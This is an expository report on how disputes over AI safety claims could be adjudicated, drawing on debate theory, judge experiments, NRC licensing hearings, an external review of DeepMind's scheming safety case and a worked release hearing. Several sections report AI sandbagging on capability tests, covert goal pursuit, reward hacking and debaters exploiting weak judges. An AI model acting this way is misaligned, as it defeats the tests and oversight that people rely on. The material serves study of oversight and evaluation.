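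A small watchdog group could therefore pass, and so lose, because it failed to find a winning set among its own arguments. A company with many staff and AI agents could search far more possibilities. The theorem is about the worst case, and many disputes with few arguments are probably easy. But a long safety case has many arguments, and its author decides how complicated they are.

The difficulty arises because each side has private arguments. If both sides knew all the rules and facts from the start, either could quickly work out who would win, and the game would take one move. Requiring both sides to disclose their arguments before a hearing would therefore help a party with few resources.

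### AI debate before a limited judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a human decides which is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes their first experiments, in which a judge had limited access to each image. Information revealed by the debaters helped the judge classify the images more accurately.

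Their theoretical result compares what a judge with limited computing time can decide with the help of one adviser or two debaters. If one adviser gives the judge an answer and a proof that the judge can check, the judge can decide the problems in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time to finish. Most computer scientists think that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

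A debate has this power because it follows only one of many possible lines of argument. If every statement has ten possible replies and the debate lasts ten rounds, there are $10^{10}$ (ten billion) possible debates. The judge hears one of them and checks the last statement. If both debaters played perfectly, this is enough, because a debater who could have won with a different reply would have given it.

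Perfect play is an extreme assumption, since even choosing what to say in a single turn can be an NP-complete problem. Later theorists have tried to do without it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2023 on debaters with limited computing time who try to convince a judge with even less. Obfuscated arguments, which are so complex that nobody can find the mistake in them, remain a problem.

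Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step is false. The judge has time to check one step. If the honest debater picks one at random, there is a 99.9% chance that it is correct, in which case the dishonest debater wins. The judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because an honest argument with 1,000 correct steps would look the same.

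In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick one and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one a person can check.

The estimator doesn't need to find the false step. It can give each step a probability of 0.999. If we treat the steps as independent, the probability that all of them are true is

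$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

which is too low to establish the conclusion. To do better, the prover must identify a step whose estimate is wrong. If it can't find the mistake either, it has nothing to point to.

But if each step had a probability of 0.9999, the result would be about 0.90. A difference of less than one thousandth in each estimate can therefore change the conclusion from doubtful to likely, and no estimator could be that precise about most real claims. The guarantee for the honest side assumes that there is a *stable* argument for the right answer, one whose conclusion still holds when the estimates are slightly wrong. A safety case that depended on a thousand steps all being almost certain would not be such an argument, even if every step were true.

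### Experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate in an experiment that resembles a small trial, with opposed advocates, a judge who only listens and, in some versions, a jury. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. People who wrongly believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed were more likely to choose exploratory research. About half the judges started with the correct general belief about their topic, and half with a false one.

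Each judge chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one answer in three turns of up to 100 words. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which a single AI expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
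| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements for single judges and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. However, the single judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If the debate had merely made them drop their false beliefs and guess, their score would have risen to 50%, which is roughly half of the 16-point gain. Their final score of 57.6% is also low for a decision with serious consequences, since a regulator with that record would get more than two in five cases wrong.

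Discussion did not improve accuracy. In one version, groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Carro and colleagues calculated the vote from answers that people had given individually, rather than running it as a separate trial. The vote result still suggests that a regulator with a panel of experts should collect each expert's written opinion before the panel meets.

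Judges were more accurate when they were highly confident. Overall, 61.3% of their judgments were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of judgments were that confident, so relying on them alone would not settle most cases.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% went from a correct answer to a wrong one after a debate, and 55.6% stayed correct. After a consultancy, where they heard only one side, 22.9% went from correct to wrong and 40.5% stayed correct. So about 13% of initially correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. In this experiment, an opponent helped these judges mainly by protecting them from a misleading expert.

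### AI models as judges

AI judges would be much cheaper than human ones, but the results for them are mixed. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to several AI models that were weaker than the debaters. With no instructions about what to believe, the models did as follows:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
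| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement of GPT-5.2 and the decline of Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate had more chances to introduce errors than to correct them.

The researchers told some models to hold a false belief about the topic, to imitate people who have one. Claude Sonnet 4 then gave the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. The model may have seemed stubborn only because it was following its instructions, which a person with a mistaken belief does not have.

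Debate can also be part of a model's training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. If a regulator used the same AI judge that a developer had trained its model to win over, the developer would have a large advantage.

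### A system with a separate AI adjudicator

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system in which several AI agents argue about questions where any position can in principle be overturned. The agents have different views about what counts as good evidence, so they start from different positions. A separate AI adjudicator evaluates their exchanges using one of eight systems of logic and one of six systems of ethics. It scores the arguments on each and combines the scores using weights the user has chosen.

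In their experiments, the adjudicator's values determined the overall direction in which the agents' beliefs moved. For a regulator, this would make the settings for those values as important as the standard of proof. An adjudicator that judged by consequences and one that judged by duties might decide differently on the same record. The regulator would have to choose and publish the settings before the hearing, because otherwise she could pick the ones that gave the verdict she wanted. Setting the weight of ethics to zero would not make the adjudicator neutral, since training also gives a language model values.

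Each agent tries to increase the strength $s$ of its main thesis. If the thesis rests on $n$ claims with an average strength of $\bar{s}$, then in the standard version

$$s = \bar{s} \times \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

A thesis with nine claims of strength 0.6 scores 0.54, higher than the 0.45 for a thesis with one claim of strength 0.9. Giovannelli and Kent intended to reward broad positions. Agents can attack any claim that another agent has rated too highly, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. But a regulator should not score safety cases this way, because developers could improve their scores by adding mediocre claims faster than challengers could answer them.

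### When the verdict follows skill

A debate helps a judge if the truth gives one side an advantage that the other side's skill cannot outweigh. AI systems are now more skilled than the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

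The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still more persuasive after the experts were coached, although the experts could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

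These experiments measured how far people's views moved, but not whether they moved towards the truth. Nobody argued the other side in the same conversation, and a regulator with a full record and months to decide is less exposed to persuasion than someone in a chat. The experiments therefore don't show that an adjudicator would rule for the better arguer. But if a company let an advanced AI system argue its case against a small group of volunteers, the group could easily lose even if it was right.

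Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems won by quickly producing more information. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A regulator could therefore limit the length of each submission and give both sides time to reply. The regulator could also give the challenger access to an AI system as capable as the developer's.

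### Where the theorems and the experiments agree and clash

In the disclosure theorems, the parties can prove whatever they reveal. Experiments also favour debate when debaters have evidence they can show. According to Carro and colleagues, early studies found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and debate beat consultancy. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found that, without such hidden evidence, debate gave no consistent gain over judges answering on their own. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognising correct answers. An adjudicator in a safety dispute should therefore insist on test logs and documents that she can check, and should expect little from an exchange of opinions.

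Theory and experiment disagree about how well a judge can cope with a single party. In theory, a sceptical judge can learn everything from one interested party that cannot say anything false, by assuming the worst about whatever it leaves out. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which consultants could say false things. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A developer's safety case also contains interpretations and predictions that nobody can verify, so the experiment is probably the better guide. It suggests that a regulator needs a challenger more when the developer's advocates are stronger.

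Irving, Christiano and Amodei expected debate to work because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues found some evidence against this in panels of seven AI judges who read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges with a correct answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The researchers had assigned the judges these beliefs, so the panels are an imperfect test of whether truth is persuasive. But the results give a regulator reason not to treat agreement among seven copies of one model as seven independent opinions.

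Neither the theorems nor the experiments have settled how long a debate should be. Limits on length stop a skilled party from overwhelming its opponent, and Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another's information. But Glazer and Rubinstein found that when each side could present only one result, even the best rule led to some wrong verdicts. Their alternative, in which the challenger picks one of the developer's claims and disproves it, produces no errors. A regulator could therefore limit how much each side writes in a hearing while letting the challenger choose which of the developer's claims to examine in full. The challenger would need access to the evidence behind all of those claims to choose well.

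## How disputed safety claims are decided and reviewed in practice

In United States reactor licensing, challengers can have judges examine specific claims a developer makes. A company that wants to build or run a reactor applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Anyone with standing, which roughly means a personal stake in the outcome, can object to the application and ask for a hearing, and independent judges rule on the objections. Outside reviewers have also published detailed objections to AI developers' safety claims, but no neutral party has ruled on those objections.

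### How a challenger gets a hearing

The NRC calls each objection a contention, and its rules of practice set conditions for admitting one. The challenger must raise a specific issue of law or fact, explain the basis for it, and offer supporting facts or expert opinion. The issue must be within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding the NRC must make before granting the licence. The challenger must also show a genuine dispute with the applicant, for example by pointing to the passage of the application she thinks is wrong.

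Someone challenging a reactor license generally cannot use a contention to argue that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety regulations are too weak. The Commission decides how much risk is acceptable when it writes the regulations, and the judges decide whether a particular reactor meets them. An AI regulator without detailed technical standards would have to argue about acceptable risk again in every case.

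Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, explains that an application becomes a contested case if the judges, who sit on a Licensing Board, admit at least one contention. The case then runs alongside the NRC staff's own safety and environmental review. According to *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, a rule the NRC proposed in March 2026, the agency uses these boards because they are independent, have legal and technical expertise, and can concentrate entirely on deciding disputes.

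The applicant normally has the burden of persuasion because it is asking for the licence, although the rules have long allowed the board to order otherwise. But the challenger must first offer some support for its challenge, or there will be no hearing. A murder trial splits the burdens the same way when the accused pleads self-defence, and the challenger corresponds to the accused.

A board decides the contentions in front of it. A ruling for the challenger on a contention can lead the NRC to refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. A ruling for the applicant settles that contention but doesn't certify the whole reactor, because the staff review everything that nobody contests.

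Most disputes end before a hearing on the evidence. According to Gayed, the NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to draw requests for a hearing. Of the 15, it expects to grant requests in about nine (60%) and to hold a hearing on the evidence in about five (a third). These forecasts count proceedings, so they don't show what share of individual contentions the boards admit or how often the boards are right.

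Applicants, challengers and the NRC together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases, or about $4 million for each proceeding that draws a request. The law firm Orrick complains in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the money has sometimes gone to long disputes over issues with little effect on safety. A rule that admits only material issues should prevent this, but a board has to judge what is material before it hears the evidence.

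### The timetable since December 2026

*Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (NRC, 2004), the NRC's last overhaul of its hearings, fitted different procedures to different kinds of case. The agency has now changed its hearings three times in just over a year.

In November 2025 the NRC removed several provisions from its rules of procedure that it considered unnecessary or duplicative. It did not ask for public comment, since the law does not require this for rules of procedure (NRC, 2025). One of the deleted provisions dealt with withholding confidential information, according to *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In May 2026 a second rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), loosened the procedure for mandatory hearings, which the law requires for some licences even if nobody objects.

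The third rule took effect on December 3, 2026, and covers contested hearings the NRC announces on or after that date. It sorts cases into three tracks. Standard cases include new reactors that don't use an already approved design, and Focused cases include most licence renewals. Expedited cases, such as small increases in a reactor's power, should take 147 to 162 days. For the other two tracks, the table shows the number of days from the hearing notice.

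| Deadline | Standard | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers must request a hearing | Day 60 | Day 45 |
| The written exchange about the request ends | Day 92 | Day 77 |
| The board rules on which contentions to admit | Day 127 | Day 107 |
| The board decides the admitted contentions | Day 262 | Day 217 |

Gayed reports the deadlines in the first and last rows, and the two in between follow by subtraction. The board has 30 to 35 days to rule on admission, then 135 days to decide the contentions in a Standard case or 110 in a Focused one. Assuming the 35-day limit is for Standard cases, both tracks leave the same 32 days for answers to the request and the challenger's reply. Boards may extend the deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances".

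The old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidence stage alone, but in practice that stage took much longer. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that whole hearings often took years. Nobody can yet say whether boards will keep to the new schedule, because the first decisions under it will come in 2027 at the earliest.

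Much of the time saved comes from starting earlier. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, but now they start as soon as the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party wants the board to resolve the contention without a hearing. This may well weaken challengers, who could previously read the staff's finished analysis before presenting their evidence. An AI regulator that wanted faster decisions would face the same choice. If it held a hearing before its own testers had finished with a model, the hearing would depend on the developer's tests and whatever the challenger could find out.

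The NRC dropped its most demanding proposal for challengers. In March it had proposed that both sides set out more of their case in their first filings, which would have in effect raised the burden of production, regardless of the formal test for admission. The final rule does not change that test, the rules on standing, or the safety standards that applicants must meet. It also keeps people's right to represent themselves without a lawyer.

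### Late objections

In the 500-euro contract dispute, the adjudicator excluded a lab report because it came too late, and the exclusion decided the case. In March, the NRC proposed a more graduated treatment of late objections. Applicants often amend their applications during a review, so the schedule allows two full rounds of contentions, each with its own hearing.

A challenger who files after the first deadline must show good cause, meaning that she is responding promptly to new and materially different information. After the record closes, she must also meet the NRC's stricter standards for reopening it, which only critical issues are supposed to satisfy. Challenges therefore become harder to raise as the decision approaches, but they are never ruled out entirely.

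Under rules like these, the plaintiff in the contract dispute would have had to explain why he could not get the document examined earlier. If the laboratory had only just discovered a way to detect the forgery, he would have had a good chance.

The test works less well when a danger is real but the challenger could have found it sooner. Suppose a watchdog group tests an AI model two months late, through disorganisation, and finds that the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The information is new to everyone, but the group could have produced it on time. Refusing to consider it would leave the public exposed to the danger because of the group's mistake. At the NRC, the staff could still act on such a discovery outside the hearing, because their duty to evaluate safety doesn't depend on any contention. A regulator that relied on hearings alone would have no other way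 to act on it.

A board's decision normally takes effect at once, even if the loser appeals. If the appeal succeeds, regulators can order a reactor to shut down. They could not do much about an AI model whose weights the developer had already published, so an AI regulator's approval of such a release should take effect only after any appeal is decided.

### How the hearings compare with the models

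Prakken's three-player game has a counterpart for most steps of an NRC hearing, but few of them match exactly.

| Step at the NRC | Nearest counterpart | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger files a contention | Asking "why?" or making a counterargument | The challenger must offer support before anyone has to answer |
| The board refuses to admit it | The *illegal* move | The board gives reasons, and the parties argue about admission first |
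| The board allocates the burden of proof | The *burden* move | A general rule does this in advance, and the board rarely needs to |
| The staff take a position | None | The staff are neither an adversary with a private interest nor the adjudicator |
| The board decides | The decision phase | The board has limited freedom to raise new issues |
| The loser asks the Commission for review | A new dialogue | The Commission also writes the rules that the board applies |

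The first row matters most for safety disputes. In Prakken's game, only the adjudicator can stop a challenger who keeps asking "why?", while at the NRC, questions without supporting facts would never reach a hearing. The NRC's rule protects applicants from endless doubt, but it is fair only if challengers can get those facts. Reactor applications are largely public, though the facts needed to challenge an AI model are often in the developer's test logs. Under the NRC's rule, a challenger would have to support her objection before she had any right to see those logs.

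In Prakken's game, private settlements bind the adjudicator. The NRC's staff guard against such settlements. If a challenger withdraws after a private deal with the applicant, only her part of the case ends, and the staff must still satisfy themselves that the reactor meets the regulations. Some applications that no one challenged also get a further check through a mandatory hearing.

The drawback is that the board considers only part of the application. It has long needed the Commission's approval to take up a serious safety issue that no party has raised, whereas Prakken's adjudicator can add the argument itself. The restriction is reasonable while a competent staff reads the whole application, but a regulator without such a staff would be better off with the freedom Prakken gives the adjudicator.

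### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's safety case

The six people who examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such procedure to use. Their *Lessons from External Review*, published in April 2026, shows how far careful critics can get without one.

DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let $H$ mean that the model causes severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own, $S$ that it is as good at acting unnoticed as the best humans, and $A$ that it has enough situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. DeepMind argued that

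$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is that severe harm would require both abilities, and the model lacks at least one. Expert opinion and an analysis of possible threats supported the first premise, and a set of tests supported the second.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and noted concerns, so that the reviewers would not influence one another. They then checked the logic step by step, mapped out ways a model used inside Google could do serious damage, and weighed the test evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

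They attacked the first premise with examples of severe harm that needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access made one change, and the ordinary controls failed to catch it.

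If this attack succeeds, it damages the second premise too, because showing that the model lacks stealth proves nothing if severe harm doesn't require stealth. The whole argument then depends on the model's lack of situational awareness. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rates the evidence on that point as weak. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show certain behaviours during testing, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the ability in actual use. This objection is an undercutter because it challenges the inference from the test results, not the results themselves.

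An adjudicator would also have questioned the reviewers. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which for financial damage meant losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that, so its case doesn't meet their definition. CrowdStrike's update does, but it was an accident. DeepMind might have replied that an AI pursuing its own goals would have to get past people who were looking for sabotage, or that it would need more than one lucky mistake. These replies may be weak, but they aren't in the published record because DeepMind had such a small part in the review.

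### The three counter-cases

The first counter-case was about the tests. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), and DeepMind had not ruled this out for Gemini. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the tests of stealth were less independent of each other than their number suggested. Partly because of this lack of independence, the reviewers gave the evidence no numerical weights. Gordon and Walton avoided adding up arguments for the same reason. The two reviewers who did the weighing found it valuable but could not use the results directly.

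The second was about human oversight. DeepMind compared the model to a human employee, since ordinary supervision usually stops employees from doing severe harm. But an AI system can work much faster than an employee, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Its supervisors may also get tired of false alarms or come to trust it too much.

In the third objection, the reviewers argued that a regulator needs more than tests of a finished model. It also needs evidence about how the company built the model and how the company is run. Aviation and nuclear power require both. Unlike the other two objections, this one could not be answered with better tests of Gemini, because somebody would have to decide whether the rules require AI developers to provide that evidence.

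### What an adjudicator would have added

The reviewers combined jobs that an adjudication dialogue keeps separate. They acted as adversaries by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, a technique that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends to counter developers' confirmation bias. They also fixed the meaning of "severe harm", decided how rigorous the argument had to be, and judged whether their own objections succeeded. They were open about this, and somebody had to do these jobs, but their conclusion that the safety case had important gaps is still one side's submission.

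A neutral adjudicator could have helped most at the start. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or across a company with roughly 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Chrome. The danger depends heavily on the answer, and an adjudicator could have obtained it in a day. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have quickly rejected the safety case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going further.

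The reviewers also applied a strict rule about unanswered objections. DeepMind had listed some possible defeaters of its own argument and called them important, but said the argument would hold for the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while the safety case has unresolved defeaters. Prakken's calculation is equally strict. As in the tent case, someone has to be able to dismiss a feeble objection, but here nobody could.

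One round of objections took about four person-months over three calendar months. A challenger in a standard NRC case has 60 days to file. A group of this size would miss a deadline like that unless a regulator gave notice of the safety case well before release or paid for more reviewers. The group would also need time to respond to the developer's answers, which this review did not have to do.

### Evidence that only the reviewer has seen

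METR has had much closer contact with a developer, Anthropic, but this gave it no power to settle their disagreement over the early warning threshold. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, Anthropic gave METR internal data on how quickly its models were improving. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

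The reason may be a good one, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. But because the evidence has not been produced, readers cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. They also cannot infer a bad result from the redaction, since they know that the evidence exists and what METR concluded from it. A challenger who thought METR too lenient or too severe could attack only its competence or independence, as if METR were an expert witness whom nobody could cross-examine.

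In a hearing, the adjudicator could order Anthropic to show the material to the other side's experts under a duty of confidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend a voluntary version, in which a developer that withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outsiders see it. The regulator could add a penalty by treating a claim as unsupported if it depends on evidence that no opposing expert may examine. An honest developer would sometimes lose its case under this rule, so the penalty suits claims on which a release depends better than it suits general research about the pace of progress.

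The NRC requires parties to keep updating their disclosures. Updates were once due every 14 days, which the NRC (2012) relaxed to once a month. Gayed reports that the new rule also generally exempts internal text and voice messages. An AI regulator should hesitate to copy that exemption, because a chat message could easily be the first record that an engineer at a developer had noticed a model recognising its safety tests.

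### Software for checking safety cases

Checking a long safety case for gaps is slow, and software could do part of it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three connected tools. A Builder helps developers write a safety case and update it with new test results. A Validator helps a government body or an accredited third party examine it. A Registry stores the approved versions.

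The Validator could check that a safety case is complete and consistent, that it follows the relevant standards, that the evidence is authentic, and that safeguards still work after deployment. These checks would be useful before a hearing, and some resemble what Gordon's mediator program did in the Pleadings Game. But the process Lee and colleagues describe has a developer and an examiner but no challenger, and a complete and consistent safety case can still depend on a false premise. The argument about stealth might pass such a check, because its flaw, if the reviewers are right, concerns what happened at CrowdStrike.

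The Registry deals with a problem that seldom arises with reactors. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. The application's owner can then hold an approved safety case for a system that no longer exists. A reactor operator who wants to change its licence terms must apply for an amendment, which gives challengers a new chance to ask for a hearing. An AI regulator could require the same for substantial model updates. It would have to define "substantial" carefully, because developers update models far more often than utilities alter reactors, and a few volunteers could not contest every version.

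## A regulator's decision between a developer and a challenger, worked through

In this invented dispute, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release an AI model, and a small research group objects that the model would help people carry out cyberattacks. They argue under the rules of Prakken's three-player game, except that the adversaries alternate turns and the regulator gives a reason for every ruling.

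### The case for release and the objections

The developer follows the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) for arguing that a model lacks the ability to add much to the risk of cyberattack. In the template's main scenario, someone without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The question is whether the model would raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the invented regulator defines "serious help" this way. Testers give the model practice systems to break into, each with a hidden string of text to find, and compare its scores with those of apprentices.

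A low score proves little if the testers drew out only part of the model's ability. Goemans and colleagues therefore include a separate claim in the safety case that the testing was thorough. They also recommend sending independent reviewers a report on the testing, with transcripts of individual runs. The developer in this invented example has submitted its scores but withheld the logs of the runs.

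The challenger's first objection, an undercutter, is that the testers stopped too early. AI agents produce tokens, which are short pieces of text, and testers usually stop them after a fixed number. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that when the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models could usually complete cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about a model's abilities is really a claim about a test configuration unless it includes an account of how testers drew those abilities out.

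The challenger also has a rebuttal. An outside laboratory used its own tools to test the model on a simulated company network, and the model completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

### The dispute, move by move

The table leaves out passes. The last column shows who is ahead after each move.

| Move | Player | Replies to | Content | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | – | The model gives attackers no serious help | Developer |
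| 2 | Challenger | 1 | Why? | Challenger |
| 3 | Developer | 2 | It scored far below an apprentice on our cyber tests | Developer |
| 4 | Challenger | 3 | The tests do not show what it can do, because its scores were still rising when you stopped | Challenger |
| 5 | Challenger | 3 | It does give serious help, because it completed the laboratory's simulated attack | Challenger |
| 6 | Developer | 4 | Why were the scores still rising? | Challenger |
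| 7 | Challenger | 6 | Why were they not? | Challenger |
| 8 | Regulator | 6 | Burden: the developer must show that they had levelled off, because only the developer has the logs | Challenger |
| 9 | Developer | 4 | They had levelled off, according to these logs | Challenger |
| 10 | Developer | 5 | The laboratory's result does not count, because its testers gave the model hints, according to this letter | Developer |
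| 11 | Regulator | 10 | Illegal: the letter came nine days late, without a good excuse | Challenger |
| 12 | Regulator | – | Terminates the pleadings | Challenger |
| 13 | Regulator | 5 | The developer's tests are stronger evidence than the laboratory's | Developer |
| 14 | Regulator | – | Terminates the decision phase | Developer |

At move 8 the regulator has to decide which side must produce evidence, because each has asked the other for it. The regulator puts the burden of production on the developer, which hands over the logs. They show that the testers allowed 50 million tokens per task and that the scores barely rose after the first 20 million. If the regulator had instead told the challenger to show that the scores were still rising, the challenger could not have done so without the logs, and the undercutter would have failed.

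The challenger's experts read the logs confidentially and find nothing to object to. They have reason to look hard, because AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models kept improving on two simulated attacks as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

The letter at move 10 comes from one of the laboratory's testers. The regulator excludes it because the developer had the laboratory's report for two months before asking about hints. The developer can also apply again and include the letter, so a mistaken exclusion would cause only a delay. The regulator would have admitted late evidence of danger.

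When the pleadings end, the laboratory's result is the only unanswered attack on the developer's argument.

### The decision

The developer ran many tests and its logs are sound, but practice tasks are simpler than real attacks, so the regulator gives the developer's argument a strength of 0.7. The laboratory's simulation was more realistic, but it covered only one network and the model usually failed, so the regulator gives the laboratory's argument 0.5. These numbers are shorthand for the regulator's judgement that the developer's argument is somewhat stronger.

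Suppose the developer has the burden of persuasion and the standard is preponderance of the evidence. Since $0.7 > 0.5$, the regulator can make move 13, which ranks the developer's argument above the laboratory's. The claim succeeds and the regulator permits the release.

Now suppose the standard is clear and convincing evidence, with a minimum strength of 0.6 and a minimum margin of 0.3. The developer's argument is strong enough, because $0.7 > 0.6$, but the margin is only $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. The regulator therefore cannot make move 13. The laboratory's result remains an unanswered attack, the developer's claim fails, and the regulator refuses the release on the same evidence.

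### Changing the settings

The next table varies the evidence, the standard and the burden of persuasion. "None" means that no working argument is left on that side.

| Situation | For safety | Against | Developer must prove safety: preponderance | Developer must prove safety: clear and convincing | Challenger must prove danger: preponderance | Challenger must prove danger: clear and convincing |
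|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7 | 0.5 | Release | Refuse | Release | Release |
| Equally strong cases | 0.6 | 0.6 | Refuse | Refuse | Release | Release |
| The developer withholds the logs | None | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| The regulator admits the letter, and nobody answers it | 0.7 | None | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| Both arguments fail | None | None | Refuse | Refuse | Release | Release |

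If both sides' results are rated 0.6, the party with the burden of persuasion loses. Prakken builds this into his rule that only a party without the burden may repeat an argument. If the challenger had to prove danger, the developer could answer the laboratory's result by repeating its own test results. The developer would then be ahead on that point unless the regulator ranked the laboratory's result higher.

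If the developer withholds the logs, it fails to meet its burden of production and the undercutter stands. In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens*, a proven exception makes an argument inapplicable, so the regulator disregards the developer's 0.7 argument entirely instead of reducing its weight. Under the preponderance standard, the regulator then refuses the release whoever has the burden of proof, because the 0.5 argument against release is unopposed.

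But if the challenger has to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, the release goes ahead, since 0.5 is below the minimum of 0.6. The developer gets permission even though it has no working argument that its model is safe, so a high standard of proof is cautious only if the developer has to meet it.

A higher standard also makes the burden of persuasion more important. On preponderance, the burden decides only ties. To see how much it decides on the higher standard, treat each possible pair of strengths as a point in a square with sides of length 1. The developer can prove safety if its strength $s$ is above 0.6 and the challenger's is below $s - 0.3$. That region has an area of

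$$\int_{0.6}^{1} (s - 0.3)\, ds = 0.2.$$

The challenger can prove danger in a region of the same size. In the other 60% of the square, neither side can prove its claim, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Real disputes would not spread evenly over the square, but many contested ones would probably fall in that middle region.

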